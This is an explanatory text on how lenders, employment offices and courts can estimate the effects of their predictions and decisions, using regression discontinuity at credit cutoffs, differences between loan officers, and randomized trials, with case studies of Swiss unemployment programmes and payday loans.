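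Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, argue that checking whether predictions of long-term unemployment are fair when the model is trained is not enough. They argue that an employment office should also predict whether the gap between women and men in actual long-term unemployment will grow once caseworkers use the predictions. They note that nobody had shown that these predictions reliably indicate how much a course would help.

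Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, give a formula for that prediction. If a is a person's gender, x her other recorded features and d the course she gets, the future rate of long-term unemployment for gender a is

Σ over x and d of P(unemployed | a, x, d) × P(x | a) × P_new(d | a, x)

The first two terms come from existing records and the third from the proposed rule. Suppose 60% of women registering at an office have few qualifications. Their rate of long-term unemployment is 40% with a course and 50% without one. For the other women, the rates are 28% and 30%. If a fifth of each group now takes the course, the overall rate is 40.6%. Under a rule that gives the course to all women with few qualifications and to nobody else, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 36%.

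The formula rests on five assumptions. The most technical is that a person's recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the course she took. The others are more likely to fail in practice:

- The records contain every common cause of the assignment and the outcome.
- The new rule gives no type of person a course that such people never took before.
- Each course remains equally effective for each type of person.
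- The mix of people who register as unemployed stays the same.

The last assumption is that the applicant pool does not change. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that this is strictly false, since a course changes the record of someone who finds work and later loses it. They hope the error is small because far more people are employed than are looking for work.

### The Swiss case study

The data cover 100,120 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept 64,296 from the German-speaking cantons and simulated new policies on half of them. In that half, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men stayed unemployed for at least 12 months, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

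The table compares doubly robust estimates of the effects of six programmes with the raw difference between participants and people who took no programme. Of the people who took no programme, 41% became long-term unemployed.

| Programme | Long-term unemployed among participants | Raw difference, points | Estimated effect, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer course | 24% | −17 | −11.4 |
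| Vocational training | 28% | −13 | −11.1 |
| Language course | 48% | +7 | −5.3 |
| Personality training | 37% | −4 | −1.8 |
| Employment programme | 46% | +5 | +1.8 |
| Job-search programme | 43% | +2 | +3.4 |

Adjusting for recorded differences reverses the result for language courses. About two-thirds of the participants were non-citizens, who had much higher rates of long-term unemployment. Such a large correction shows that caseworkers did not assign people at random, so the estimates depend on whether the records contain everything the caseworkers considered. The Swiss data are unusually good because they include information about the caseworkers and their assessments of clients' prospects, while most lenders have nothing comparable.

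The next table shows the predicted effect of following the Flemish approach and giving each person the most effective programme that still has room.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual outcomes | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Unconstrained risk scores, existing places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal-opportunity risk scores, existing places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Unconstrained risk scores, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
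| Equal-opportunity risk scores, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Requiring equal opportunity in the risk scores left a larger gap between women and men because it lowered women's predicted risk, so fewer of them reached the front of the queue for the effective courses. The Austrian approach produced the same overall unemployment as the Flemish one and a slightly larger gap, which counts against the argument that withholding courses from high-risk people is more efficient. Assigning people to random programmes instead of the best available one raised overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with the existing number of places.

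Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rely on. Zezulka and Genin report a standard error of 0.06 points for the effect of vocational training, but only 858 people in the whole sample took it. The sampling error in those participants' unemployment rate alone is about 1.5 points. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they have not accounted for uncertainty in the individual effects. The predictions for five times as many places also assume that vocational training would work as well for about 2,100 people as it did for 423, even if they compete for the same jobs.

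The finding about equal opportunity seems more reliable than the size of the change in the gap, because it follows from who gets priority and appeared under both ways of assigning programmes. Zezulka and Genin recommend that offices design such policies so that they can be evaluated later, for example by making some assignments random.

### Three ways to separate a prediction from its effect

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, follows its theorem about deterministic predictions with three conditions under which an analyst can recover the effect of predictions from logged data.

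**Randomness in the predictions.** If the old model sometimes gave similar people different predictions, the analyst can compare their outcomes to estimate the effect of the prediction. The analyst can then evaluate any new model whose predictions the old one could also have made. The noise that some institutions add to their predictions to protect privacy would be enough. If that noise is never larger than five points, the data support conclusions about new predictions within five points of the old ones. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that random predictions in lending would mean random interest rates, and say that regulation currently prevents this.

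**A predictor more complex than the outcome relation.** Suppose a person's later outcome is 2x + 3ŷ, where x is her feature and ŷ the prediction, and the old model predicted ŷ = x² + x. The recorded outcomes then follow the curve 5x + 3x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the whole x² term to the prediction and recover the correct coefficient of 3. This estimate depends entirely on knowing that the direct effect is linear, because the same records would arise if predictions had no effect and x affected the outcome directly through 5x + 3x².

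Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang expect this condition to hold often, because modern predictors are very complex and they see no reason for the direct effect of the features to have the same form. But the two forms could be similar, because a lender trains its predictor to match repayment, so the predictor will tend to be nonlinear in the features where repayment is.

**Discrete predictions with separable effects.** When the classifier only approves or rejects, outcomes jump at the cutoff while people's features change smoothly, so the jump measures the effect of approval at the cutoff. Extending this estimate to everyone requires assuming separability, which means that the outcome is the sum of a smooth effect of the features and an effect of the decision. Approval then adds the same amount at every score. In the earlier example with a cutoff of 650, this assumption would put Δ at +10 for applicants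 with a score of 620, where the gradual function gives +4 and the steep one −20. The assumption is hard to accept for lending because a loan's effect depends on whether the borrower can repay it, and that variation is the reason for estimating an impact function at all.

The researchers tested all three conditions in the census simulation where their regression had failed. They changed the old predictor by adding random noise, giving it squared features or rounding its output. In each case, the regression predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as one trained on data from that model. With 200,000 records, a little noise was enough. With neural networks, including the old predictions helped once the predictor had more internal units than the function that generated the outcomes. The researchers built the simulated outcomes to satisfy the conditions, so the tests show that ordinary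 regression can exploit these conditions but don't show that real outcomes satisfy them.

### Why small changes are safer

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang advise institutions to use such estimates for small, gradual changes to a model. With 5,000 records, their estimates became less accurate and more variable as the new model's predictions differed more from the old model's.

Another of their results supports the same advice. Suppose each one-point increase in a prediction raises the outcome by α, and an analyst ignores this and predicts outcomes from features alone. When the institution changes its model, the analyst's mean squared error rises by

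α² × (average squared difference between the new and old predictions)

With α = 0.5, the increase is 25 if all predictions move by 10 points and 1 if they all move by 2 points. Small changes limit the damage even when the analyst has misunderstood the effect.

The advice is harder to apply to approvals. A lender that lowers its credit score cutoff from 650 to 645 changes few decisions, but each newly approved person gets a whole loan, which can affect them greatly. The lender does get evidence about people at 645 before it decides about those at 620.

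Institutions also have to keep the right records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang urge them to log their models' predictions, which few public datasets contain. Raji and colleagues note, for example, that New York City publishes extensive information on its pretrial risk tool but not how judges' release decisions vary with the score. Without that information, an analyst cannot trace how the tool affects outcomes through judges' decisions.

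### Worst-case bounds

When overlap fails for some applicants, an analyst can still calculate the best and worst results that the records allow. Suppose the savings example includes another 300 applicants, with lower scores than the original 1,000. The old rule always rejected these 300, and the new rule would always approve them. They save 6% of their income on average after rejection, and savings rates can range from 0 to 40%.

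The lottery shows that the new rule adds 2.4 points for each of the first 1,000 people, or 2,400 in total. If approval reduced the savings of all 300 others to zero, they would lose 6 points each, or 1,800 in total. If it raised all of them to 40%, they would gain 34 points each, or 10,200. The change in the overall average is therefore between

(2,400 − 1,800) / 1,300 = +0.5 and (2,400 + 10,200) / 1,300 = +9.7

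The new rule raises the average even in the worst case, apart from sampling error. This remains true for up to 400 newly approved applicants. With 500, the range is −0.4 to +12.9, so the records are no longer enough to tell whether the rule helps. The effect on the newly approved applicants alone could be anywhere from −6 to +34, which the overall average does not show.

Narrower bounds need further assumptions. In the example with a cutoff of 650, suppose the lender knows that Δ is +10 at the cutoff and assumes that it falls by at most s points for each point of score below the cutoff. Applicants spread evenly between 620 and 650 are 15 points below the cutoff on average, so their average gain is at least 10 − 15s. Lowering the cutoff to 620 helps them on average if s is below two-thirds. The gradual function meets this condition with a slope of 0.2, but the steep one has a slope of 1 and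 does not. The lender has to justify its choice of s with evidence from outside its own records.

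## Natural experiments at cutoffs and between decision-makers

A lender with a strict cutoff can still learn the impact function at one score, the cutoff. If the cutoff is 650, applicants who score 649 and 650 are nearly the same kind of borrower, but only the second gets a loan. Chance can also create different decisions for similar applicants when it determines which loan officer reads an application, because some officers approve more readily than others. Economists call these situations natural experiments because similar people get different decisions for reasons that have little to do with their prospects, even though nobody planned a trial.

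### The jump at a cutoff

A *regression discontinuity* design compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. If average outcomes with a loan and without one both change smoothly with the score, the effect at a cutoff c is

Δ(c) = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the average later outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from above, where everyone has a loan. The second is the average as the score approaches from below, where nobody has one. Here are some made-up figures for a cutoff of 650:

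| Score at application | Decision | Average score a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 630 | Reject | 635 |
| 640 | Reject | 645 |
| 660 | Approve | 677 |
| 670 | Approve | 689 |

People who started at 660 end up 32 points ahead of those who started at 640, but they were already 20 points ahead before anyone got a loan. The analyst therefore extends the trend on each side to the cutoff of 650. At that point, the trend for rejected applicants gives a later score of 655 and the trend for approved applicants gives 665, so the effect of a loan is +10 points for applicants who score 650. Using only people very close to the cutoff makes the estimate noisy because there are few of them, while using a wider range makes the estimate depend on whether the trends are really straight lines.

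At many lenders, passing the cutoff only raises the chance of a loan. The analyst then divides one jump by another:

effect of a loan = (jump in the average outcome) / (jump in the share who get a loan)

If the share of applicants with a loan jumps from 20% to 65% at the cutoff and later scores drop by 9 points, the effect of a loan is −9 / 0.45 = −20 points. This "fuzzy" design measures the effect on applicants at the cutoff who get a loan if they land just above it and don't if they land just below. It does not measure the effect on people who would have borrowed from a competitor if rejected, or people whom a later fraud check would have stopped.

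### Payday loans in Britain and America

The best evidence of this kind on credit scores comes from payday loans. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) uses records of nearly every payday loan in the United Kingdom in 2012 and 2013. The average loan was £260 for 17 days, at annual rates of around 500%. Eleven large lenders also supplied their rejected applications, the credit scores they gave applicants and the cutoffs they used, and a credit bureau matched the applicants to their credit files.

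Among 735,192 first-time applicants, passing a lender's cutoff raised the chance of getting a payday loan within a week by 45 percentage points. The loans seem to have helped at first, since for the first few months borrowers were slightly less likely to exceed their overdraft limits or fall behind on other debts. But between 6 and 12 months after applying, they were 31 percentage points more likely to have missed a payment on another kind of credit, an increase of two-thirds.

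A payday loan also lowered a borrower's credit score by 25.7 points, on top of an average drop of 31.7 points across the sample between January 2011 and January 2014. Because the bureau supplied scores only once a year, the 25.7-point figure averages over people who had borrowed two years earlier and people who had borrowed the month before. Gathergood and colleagues caution that bureau scores matter less in Britain than in the United States, since British lenders mostly compute their own.

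American results look different. *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, 2012) followed 38,220 people who first applied to one large payday lender between 2001 and 2004. The applicants' credit scores were already very low, averaging 513 against 680 in the general population. The lender approved people who scored above a cutoff on a separate score from the company Teletrack. Bhutta and colleagues call the long-run effect on credit scores "a precise zero", since applicants just above and just below the cutoff had much the same credit scores for years afterward.

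The loans could have harmed some borrowers even with zero effect on the average score. Skiba and Tobacman (2019), in *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?*, also used a payday lender's approval cutoff and found that loans doubled the rate of personal bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is rare enough for both results to be true. If loans pushed 2 more borrowers in 100 into bankruptcy and each of them lost 150 points, the average score would fall by only 3 points.

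### Officers who disagree

Suppose a branch has a strict loan officer who approves 60% of applicants and a lenient one who approves 80%, and applicants see whichever is free. The two officers' applicants are then alike on average, so any difference in later scores comes from the extra approvals:

effect of approval = (average outcome with the lenient officer − average outcome with the strict one) / (difference in approval rates)

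The calculation works even if the officers rely on information they never write down, whereas the reweighting methods fail in that case. But the calculation measures the effect only on a particular set of people.

| Applicants | Share | Strict officer | Lenient officer | Effect of approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 60% | Approves | Approves | +20 |
| Disputed | 20% | Rejects | Approves | −10 |
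| Weak | 20% | Rejects | Rejects | −40 |

The lenient officer's applicants average 0.2 × 10 = 2 points lower a year later. Dividing this difference by the share of applicants who are disputed gives −2 / 0.2 = −10. This is the effect on the disputed applicants, the only ones for whom the choice of officer mattered. The average effect across all applicants is +2.

The design also requires the lenient officer to approve everyone the strict one would. Suppose instead that 25% of applicants would get a loan only from the lenient officer and 5% only from the strict one, and that the effect of a loan is −10 for the first group and +20 for the second. Approval rates still differ by 20 points, but the formula now gives (0.25 × −10 − 0.05 × 20) / 0.2 = −17.5, which is lower than the effect on either group.

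*High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017) applied this design to a British lender with 326 officers in 23 stores. A typical first loan was £200 for six months, at an average annual rate above 700%. Officers could approve or refuse a loan but could not change its terms. Within a store, chance determined which officer an applicant saw, except that the lender tried to match applicants with officers who spoke their language. The analysis therefore compares applicants of the same nationality who came to the same store in the same week.

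An officer's leniency is measured as the share of other applicants the officer approved that month, minus the store's share. The applicant's own decision is left out so that it can't influence the measure. Across 51,355 first-time applicants, having an officer who was 10 points more lenient raised the chance of a loan by only 2.2 points, because leniency in a single month is a noisy measure. A year later, the more lenient officers' applicants had credit scores 0.22% lower. Dividing 0.22% by 0.022, the increase in the chance of a loan, gives an effect of −10% per loan. The effect was already −4.7% in the quarter of application. For someone with the average starting score of 539, these are losses of about 25 points in that quarter and 50 points after a year.

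The same lender required a minimum credit score of 400 for standard approval, so Liberman and colleagues could also run a regression discontinuity. The chance of getting a loan jumped by about 25 percentage points at 400, but later credit scores showed no jump there. The estimated effect on credit scores after a year was about −1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 99% confidence interval excluded the −10% estimate from the officer design.

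Both estimates may be right, because they apply to different borrowers. Liberman and colleagues argue that other lenders see an expensive loan as a sign that a borrower is in difficulty. This changes their view of a borrower with a score of 539, but they already assume that a borrower with a score of 400 is in difficulty. Liberman and colleagues describe the officer estimate as the effect on the average applicant, although strictly it is the effect on applicants about whom the officers would disagree.

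### The measured effects and the assumed points

| Study | Whose effect | Horizon | Effect of a loan on the credit score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathergood and colleagues, UK | First-time applicants at lenders' cutoffs | Up to two years | −25.7 points |
| Bhutta and colleagues, US | First-time applicants at one lender's cutoff | Several years | About zero |
| Liberman and colleagues, UK, officers | Applicants on whom officers disagree | Same quarter; one year | −4.7%; −10% |
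| Liberman and colleagues, UK, cutoff | Applicants with a score near 400 | One year | About −1%, not distinguishable from zero |

None of these loans raised scores on average. The one-step model, which assumes that borrowers gain 75 points for repaying and lose 150 for defaulting, also predicts an average loss when fewer than two-thirds repay. At Liberman and colleagues' lender, 35% of loans went into default for at least a month, so the model predicts an average change of 0.65 × 75 − 0.35 × 150 = −3.75 points, but the officer design found a loss of about 50. The British bureau's scale differs from FICO's, and the disputed applicants probably default more often than the average borrower, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

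The timing is harder to reconcile with the model, because scores dropped in the quarter of application, when borrowers were, if anything, less likely to be in default than they would have been without the loan. Liberman and colleagues also found that scores fell that quarter even for borrowers who never defaulted. A year later, these borrowers' average score was close to that of the defaulters. This comparison is only descriptive, but it suggests that taking out this kind of loan affected the score more than repaying it did.

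Bhutta and colleagues note that payday loans in America don't directly affect credit scores. Repaying or defaulting on one has a direct effect of zero points and can change a score only indirectly, such as when the borrower falls behind on a credit card. The right point values therefore depend on which lenders report to the bureaus and how a scoring formula treats each type of loan. Car loans and mortgages may well behave more as the model assumes, but studies of payday loans can't show that.

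The chance of repayment at a given score isn't fixed either. Dobbie and Skiba (2013), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, used jumps in the loan amounts available to payday borrowers and found that people were less likely to default on larger loans. A lender that changes both its cutoff and its loan sizes would need to re-estimate repayment as well as impact.

A borrower's score can also fall without any real damage to her finances. In a 2017 draft, Liberman and colleagues reported more court judgments for debt a year after the loan. In the later version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2020), they conclude that the loans reduced scores and later bank credit but did not affect repayment. If so, the loans changed what lenders believed about borrowers without changing borrowers' ability to repay.

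### The same designs in schools, colleges and courts

Wisconsin gives schools a prediction of whether each middle-school student will graduate on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes the lists that schools receive twice a year, with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. Students just on either side of the line between two labels have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in graduation rates at that line would measure the effect of the label.

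Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied nearly a decade of this system's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) and found that its predictions ranked students accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, by Liu and colleagues, summarizes the evidence as "weak or null effects". A label can help only if a school acts on it, so if schools gave yellow and red students the same support, graduation rates would not jump at the cutoff between the two labels, even if that support worked well. Perdomo and colleagues also question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines who drops out.

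College admission has a much clearer effect. *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (Zimmerman, 2014) compared Florida applicants whose school grades fell just above and just below the admission threshold of a large public university. Those just above were much more likely to attend any university, and admission raised marginal students' earnings by 22% between 8 and 14 years after high school. This suggests that even the weakest students the university would take benefit from college, but it doesn't show what would happen to students with much lower grades.

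*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) uses differences between bail judges to estimate how detention affects defendants. Courts in Philadelphia and Miami assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges detained more people than others. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced later employment in the formal economy, but had no detectable overall effect on future crime. The estimates apply only to defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain.

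### From 650 to 580

A lender can learn a good deal from a regression discontinuity at 650 about moving its cutoff to 645, but very little about moving it to 580. Two impact functions from earlier both equal +10 at 650, so the design can't distinguish between them, even though the gradual one falls by 0.2 points for each point of score below the cutoff and the steep one falls by 1.

| New cutoff | Average effect on new borrowers, gradual | Average effect on new borrowers, steep | Effect at the new cutoff, gradual | Effect at the new cutoff, steep |
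| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 645 | +9.5 | +7.5 | +9 | +5 |
| 620 | +7 | −5 | +4 | −20 |
| 580 | +3 | −25 | −4 | −60 |

The averages assume that the new borrowers' scores are spread evenly. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) states more generally that it is impossible to learn about effects arbitrarily far from the cutoff without further assumptions. This makes it hard to estimate the effects of fairness rules, which may require a large change in one group's cutoff.

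The payday data show the risk of using an ordinary regression to estimate effects away from the cutoff. Gathergood and colleagues fitted one to all applications, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age and income, and let the effect differ by tenth of the lender's credit score. A payday loan was associated with a loss of about 58 points in the lowest tenth and a gain of about 16 in the highest. The regression gives −6.8 points for the sixth tenth, which contains the cutoff, while the regression discontinuity gives −25.7 at the cutoff itself. The two methods cover slightly different people, but if the regression is that far off where it can be checked, its estimates for the lowest and highest tenths deserve little trust. Gathergood and colleagues themselves call these estimates suggestive and most likely biased.

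Better-founded methods add a specific assumption, and Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) review several in *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Dong and Lewbel use the slopes on the two sides of the cutoff to estimate how the effect changes near it. In the made-up data above, later scores rise by 1.2 points per point of initial score among approved applicants and by 1.0 among rejected ones, so the effect rises by 0.2 per point near the cutoff. This gives an effect of +9 at 645, provided the curves have no kink at 650. The steep function does have a kink there, and even a smooth curve could bend a lot between 650 and 580.

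Angrist and Rokkanen look for characteristics that explain why the score predicts the outcome. If people with the same income, debts and job history had similar outcomes regardless of score, an analyst could compare approved and rejected applicants far from the cutoff. A lender's score tends to contain useful information beyond any short list of characteristics, so the analyst would need to check this assumption on each side of the cutoff. Under the separability condition in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the effect is the same at every score, so an estimate at the cutoff would apply to all applicants. The difference between borrowers at 539 and at 400 in the British data is a reason to doubt that condition.

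### A second cutoff

If two groups of applicants face different cutoffs, people with the same score between those cutoffs get different decisions. Cattaneo and colleagues use this to estimate effects at those scores. Suppose a bank requires a score of at least 580 in the north and 650 in the south, and wants to know the effect of a loan on northern applicants with a score of 620.

| | North, average score a year later | South, average score a year later |
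| --- | --- | --- |
| Just below 580, rejected in both regions | 583 | 588 |
| At 620, approved only in the north | 622 | 628 |

Comparing the two regions directly at 620 gives an effect of −6, but northerners do 5 points worse even when neither region lends. If that gap is the same at 620, northern applicants would have averaged 628 − 5 = 623 without a loan, so the effect is 622 − 623 = −1. If the gap at 620 were 10 points, the effect would be +4. The bank can partly test the assumption that the gap doesn't vary with score by checking whether it is constant below 580, where both regions reject everyone.

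Cattaneo and colleagues apply the method to ACCES, a Colombian programme of subsidized student loans. Each student gets a position from 1 (the best) to 1,000 based on a national exam. Until 2008, students nationwide needed a position of 850 or better to qualify. From 2009, the cutoff varied by region and year. In a sample of students who faced a cutoff of either 850 or 571, those who barely qualified were 12.5 percentage points more likely to enroll in higher education than those who barely missed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 21.9. This figure averages the jumps in enrollment at the two cutoffs, which are far apart in the exam distribution. Comparing students who faced different cutoffs can add estimates for positions between 571 and 850, but not for positions worse than 850, because students there didn't qualify under either cutoff.

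A lender that changes its cutoff can make a similar comparison over time. Suppose it lowers the cutoff from 650 to 620. Applicants with a score of 635 used to gain 5 points in the year after a rejection, and now gain 3 in the year after an approval. Meanwhile, the economy has worsened, and applicants with a score of 610, whom the lender rejects in both periods, have gone from gaining 5 points to gaining 1. If the downturn reduced both groups' gains by the same 4 points, applicants at 635 would have gained 1 point without a loan, so the effect of the loan is +2 points. A lender that lowers the cutoff in steps can estimate the effect of each step before taking the next. However, a lower cutoff may also attract different applicants, in which case people with a score of 635 before and after the change are no longer comparable.

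Differences between officers can be used to estimate the impact function in much the same way. If three officers approve 50%, 60% and 80% of applicants, comparing the first two gives the effect of lending to the applicants they disagree about, and comparing the last two gives the effect for a riskier group. If the second effect is much worse, lending further down the ranking probably does more harm. These comparisons can't show the effect on applicants whom even the most lenient officer rejects.

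### When the comparison fails

Applicants who know the cutoff may be able to score just above it. Suppose a fifth of the people just above 650 got there with a credit coach's help, and they are organized enough that their scores would have risen 15 points more than other people's even without a loan. They add 0.2 × 15 = 3 points to the estimated effect. Such sorting usually leaves too many applicants just above the cutoff and too few just below, so researchers test whether the number of applicants jumps at that point. Gathergood and colleagues found no jump, as expected when lenders keep their scoring formulas secret.

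Liberman and colleagues found a statistically significant irregularity in the number of applicants at the 400 cutoff. They argue that the number jumps at many other scores too, with no sign of people clustering above the cutoff, and that applicants on the two sides have similar ages and shares of men and single people. Their finding of zero effect is still somewhat less secure than it would be if the test had found no irregularity.

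A second rule at the same cutoff is harder to detect. If a score of 650 also brings a lower interest rate, or a credit card company also uses 650 as its cutoff, the jump measures the combined effect of everything that changes there. Checking that applicants were alike beforehand, as Gathergood and colleagues did for missed payments and debts in the year before the application, won't reveal a second rule. The analyst has to find out what else depends on the score. A cutoff that a lender sets on its own private score is less likely to have this problem than a round number on a score the whole market uses.

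Comparisons between loan officers have a similar problem, since a lenient officer might also give bad financial advice. Liberman and colleagues consider this unlikely because British law forbids loan officers to advise applicants, and borrowers never deal with the officer again. They also dropped 37,118 applications made by phone or online, where officers passed callers to one another and assignment was clearly not random.

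Rejected applicants who borrow elsewhere complicate all of these studies. Among the first-time applicants studied by Gathergood and colleagues, 50.7% got a loan from the first lender they tried, 56.1% had one from some lender within a week, and 63% had one by the end of the data. The jump at the cutoff in the share with a loan therefore shrinks from 45 percentage points after a week to 38 after two years. A researcher who sees only one lender's records would count some people who borrowed elsewhere as having no loan, and could mistake a harmful loan for a harmless one. Gathergood and colleagues make this criticism of the study by Liberman and colleagues, whose lender had about 2% of the market. The loans and borrowers in the two studies also differed, so this may not fully explain why their results at the cutoff differ. In an early draft of their bankruptcy study, Skiba and Tobacman (2010)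 found larger effects where the payday lender had fewer competitors, which would make sense if rejected applicants there had fewer other lenders to try.

Whether to correct for borrowing elsewhere depends on the question. The effect of having a payday loan from any lender is −25.7 points, which is the estimate a regulator needs when considering a ban on payday loans. Since the chance of having a loan jumps by 45 points at the cutoff, this effect amounts to a drop of roughly 11.6 points among all applicants there. A single lender needs this smaller estimate to know what a slightly lower cutoff would do to its applicants, because some of them would have found a loan anyway and others would fail its later checks.

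## Randomized trials of the decision

A lender can also create the comparison it needs by deciding some applications by lottery.

In the earlier example of the loan officer who favoured steady jobs, approval appeared to add 9.2 points but actually subtracted 2.5. A lottery that picked 50 of those 100 applicants for approval would have shown the true effect without anyone measuring job security. About half of each group, approved and rejected, would have had steady jobs. Approved applicants would have gained (17 − 10) / 2 = 3.5 points on average and rejected ones (12 + 0) / 2 = 6, a difference of −2.5.

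A lottery also creates overlap. The lender with a strict cutoff of 650 could not tell the gradual impact function from the steep one because it never lent to anyone below 650. It could instead approve a random half of the applicants between 620 and 650. That half would end up about 7 points ahead of the rest if the gradual function is right and about 5 points behind if the steep one is.

### Designing a trial near the cutoff

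The trial needs to include only the applicants for whom the lender might change its decision. If the lender is considering lowering its cutoff from 650 to 620, those are the applicants who score at least 620 but below 650. The lender still approves everyone at 650 or above and rejects everyone below 620.

The random draw should come after any human judgement that it could influence. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, describe a South African trial in which loan officers first divided the applicants they were rejecting into marginal and hopeless cases. A computer program then randomly picked some of the marginal applicants for approval. If officers had seen the draw first, they could have labelled any selected applicant they thought risky as hopeless, removing her from the trial.

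Applicants can have different chances of approval as long as the lender records those chances. In South Africa, the program gave marginal applicants with better credit scores a 50% chance and the others a 25% chance. People with better scores therefore made up 86% of those it picked and 71% of those it didn't, so a raw comparison would have made the loans look more beneficial than they were. Karlan and Zinman adjusted for each applicant's chance of approval.

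The lender also has to track the people it rejected, who have little reason to respond. Credit bureaus can supply scores for nearly everyone. To measure other outcomes, Karlan and Zinman hired a survey firm and did not tell it about the experiment or the lender. The firm surveyed 80% of the applicants' households, with similar rates for both groups.

The lender should choose which outcomes to measure, and when, before it sees any results. If the loan has no effect, an analyst who tests 20 outcomes at the 5% level will still find, on average, one statistically significant result. For example, the lender could commit in writing to comparing credit scores two years after application and reporting how many people in each group have no score.

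### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose later credit scores have a standard deviation σ of 60 points and the lender wants to detect an average effect δ of 5 points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% significance test. The number of applicants in each arm, approved or rejected, is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 3,600 / 25 ≈ 2,300

| What the trial has to detect | Applicants per arm |
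| --- | --- |
| Average effect of 10 points | 600 |
| Average effect of 5 points | 2,300 |
| Average effect of 5 points, if only half of the winners end up with a loan | 9,000 |
| 5-point difference in effect between two groups of equal size | 9,000 |
| The same difference, if one group is 18% of applicants | 15,300 |

Comparing a loan's effect on two equally large groups takes four times as many applicants as estimating its average effect with the same precision, because each group supplies only half of the data and the variances of the two estimates add. A trial large enough to show that loans help applicants on average may therefore be much too small to show whether they help one racial group less than another.

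Adjusting for applicants' starting scores often makes a trial more precise, but it won't help much here because all the applicants start within 30 points of each other. A lender worried about defaults can lower the chance of approval. With a 25% chance, it needs about 6,000 applicants in total rather than 4,500, but it makes only 1,500 extra loans rather than 2,300.

### Marginal applicants in South Africa

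The lender in Karlan and Zinman's trial offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income. Over two months in 2004, officers at eight branches labelled 787 first-time applicants as marginal rejects, and the program assigned 325 of them to approval. Branch staff, whose pay depended partly on repayment, made the final decision. They lent to 53% of the people assigned to approval and 2% of the rest.

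The table shows the effect of being assigned to approval. The effect of getting a loan is about twice as large, because assignment raised the chance of getting one by about 50 percentage points.

| Outcome | Time after application | Effect of assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a credit score | 13–15 months | +6.7 percentage points |
| Has a credit score | 25–27 months | +5.9 percentage points |
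| Credit score, among people who have one | 13–15 months | +1.5 points (standard error 4.6) |
| Credit score, among people who have one | 25–27 months | +0.7 points (standard error 4.8) |
| Applicant has a job | 6–12 months | +10.8 percentage points |
| Household went hungry in the past month | 6–12 months | −5.8 percentage points |
| Index of mental health | 6–12 months | −0.15 standard deviations |

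The loans seem to have helped people keep their jobs, perhaps by paying for transport to work. They made no visible difference to credit scores, but the trial was small. After two years, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a loan was about −17 to +20 points. If the two scoring scales are comparable, that rules out a loss as large as the 25.7 points that Gathergood and colleagues found for British payday loans. It doesn't rule out effects as large as those in the gradual and steep examples.

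The comparison of scores is also flawed despite the lottery, because approval gave more people a score and the two scored groups are therefore no longer quite alike. The extra people make up about 7% of the scored applicants in the approval group. If their scores averaged 60 points lower than everyone else's, they would lower that group's average by about 4 points and hide a gain of the same size.

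Food consumption improved among men but not women, and the decline in mental health was clear only among women. These differences are suggestive at best, because each comparison involves about 310 people of each sex and the mental-health data cover only about 250 people in total.

### A credit-builder loan in St. Louis

A credit-builder loan lets a borrower build a repayment record without receiving money up front. In the version studied in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022), a credit union puts $600 in a locked account. The member pays about $54 a month for a year, and each payment releases $50. Credit bureaus record this as an ordinary instalment loan.

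The researchers randomized how easy it was to sign up. Of 1,531 interested members, about half could enroll immediately. The others were told they first had to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education, but staff did not enforce this. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group and 12% of the second had taken the loan.

Averaged over follow-ups at about 6, 12 and 18 months, the easier offer changed credit scores by −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Burke and colleagues reasonably call this effect of the offer a rather precise zero, but the effect of the loan itself is much less certain. The offer changed the behaviour of only 18% of members, so the estimated effect of the loan on those members is −1.9 / 0.18, or about −11 points, with a confidence interval from −40 to +19.

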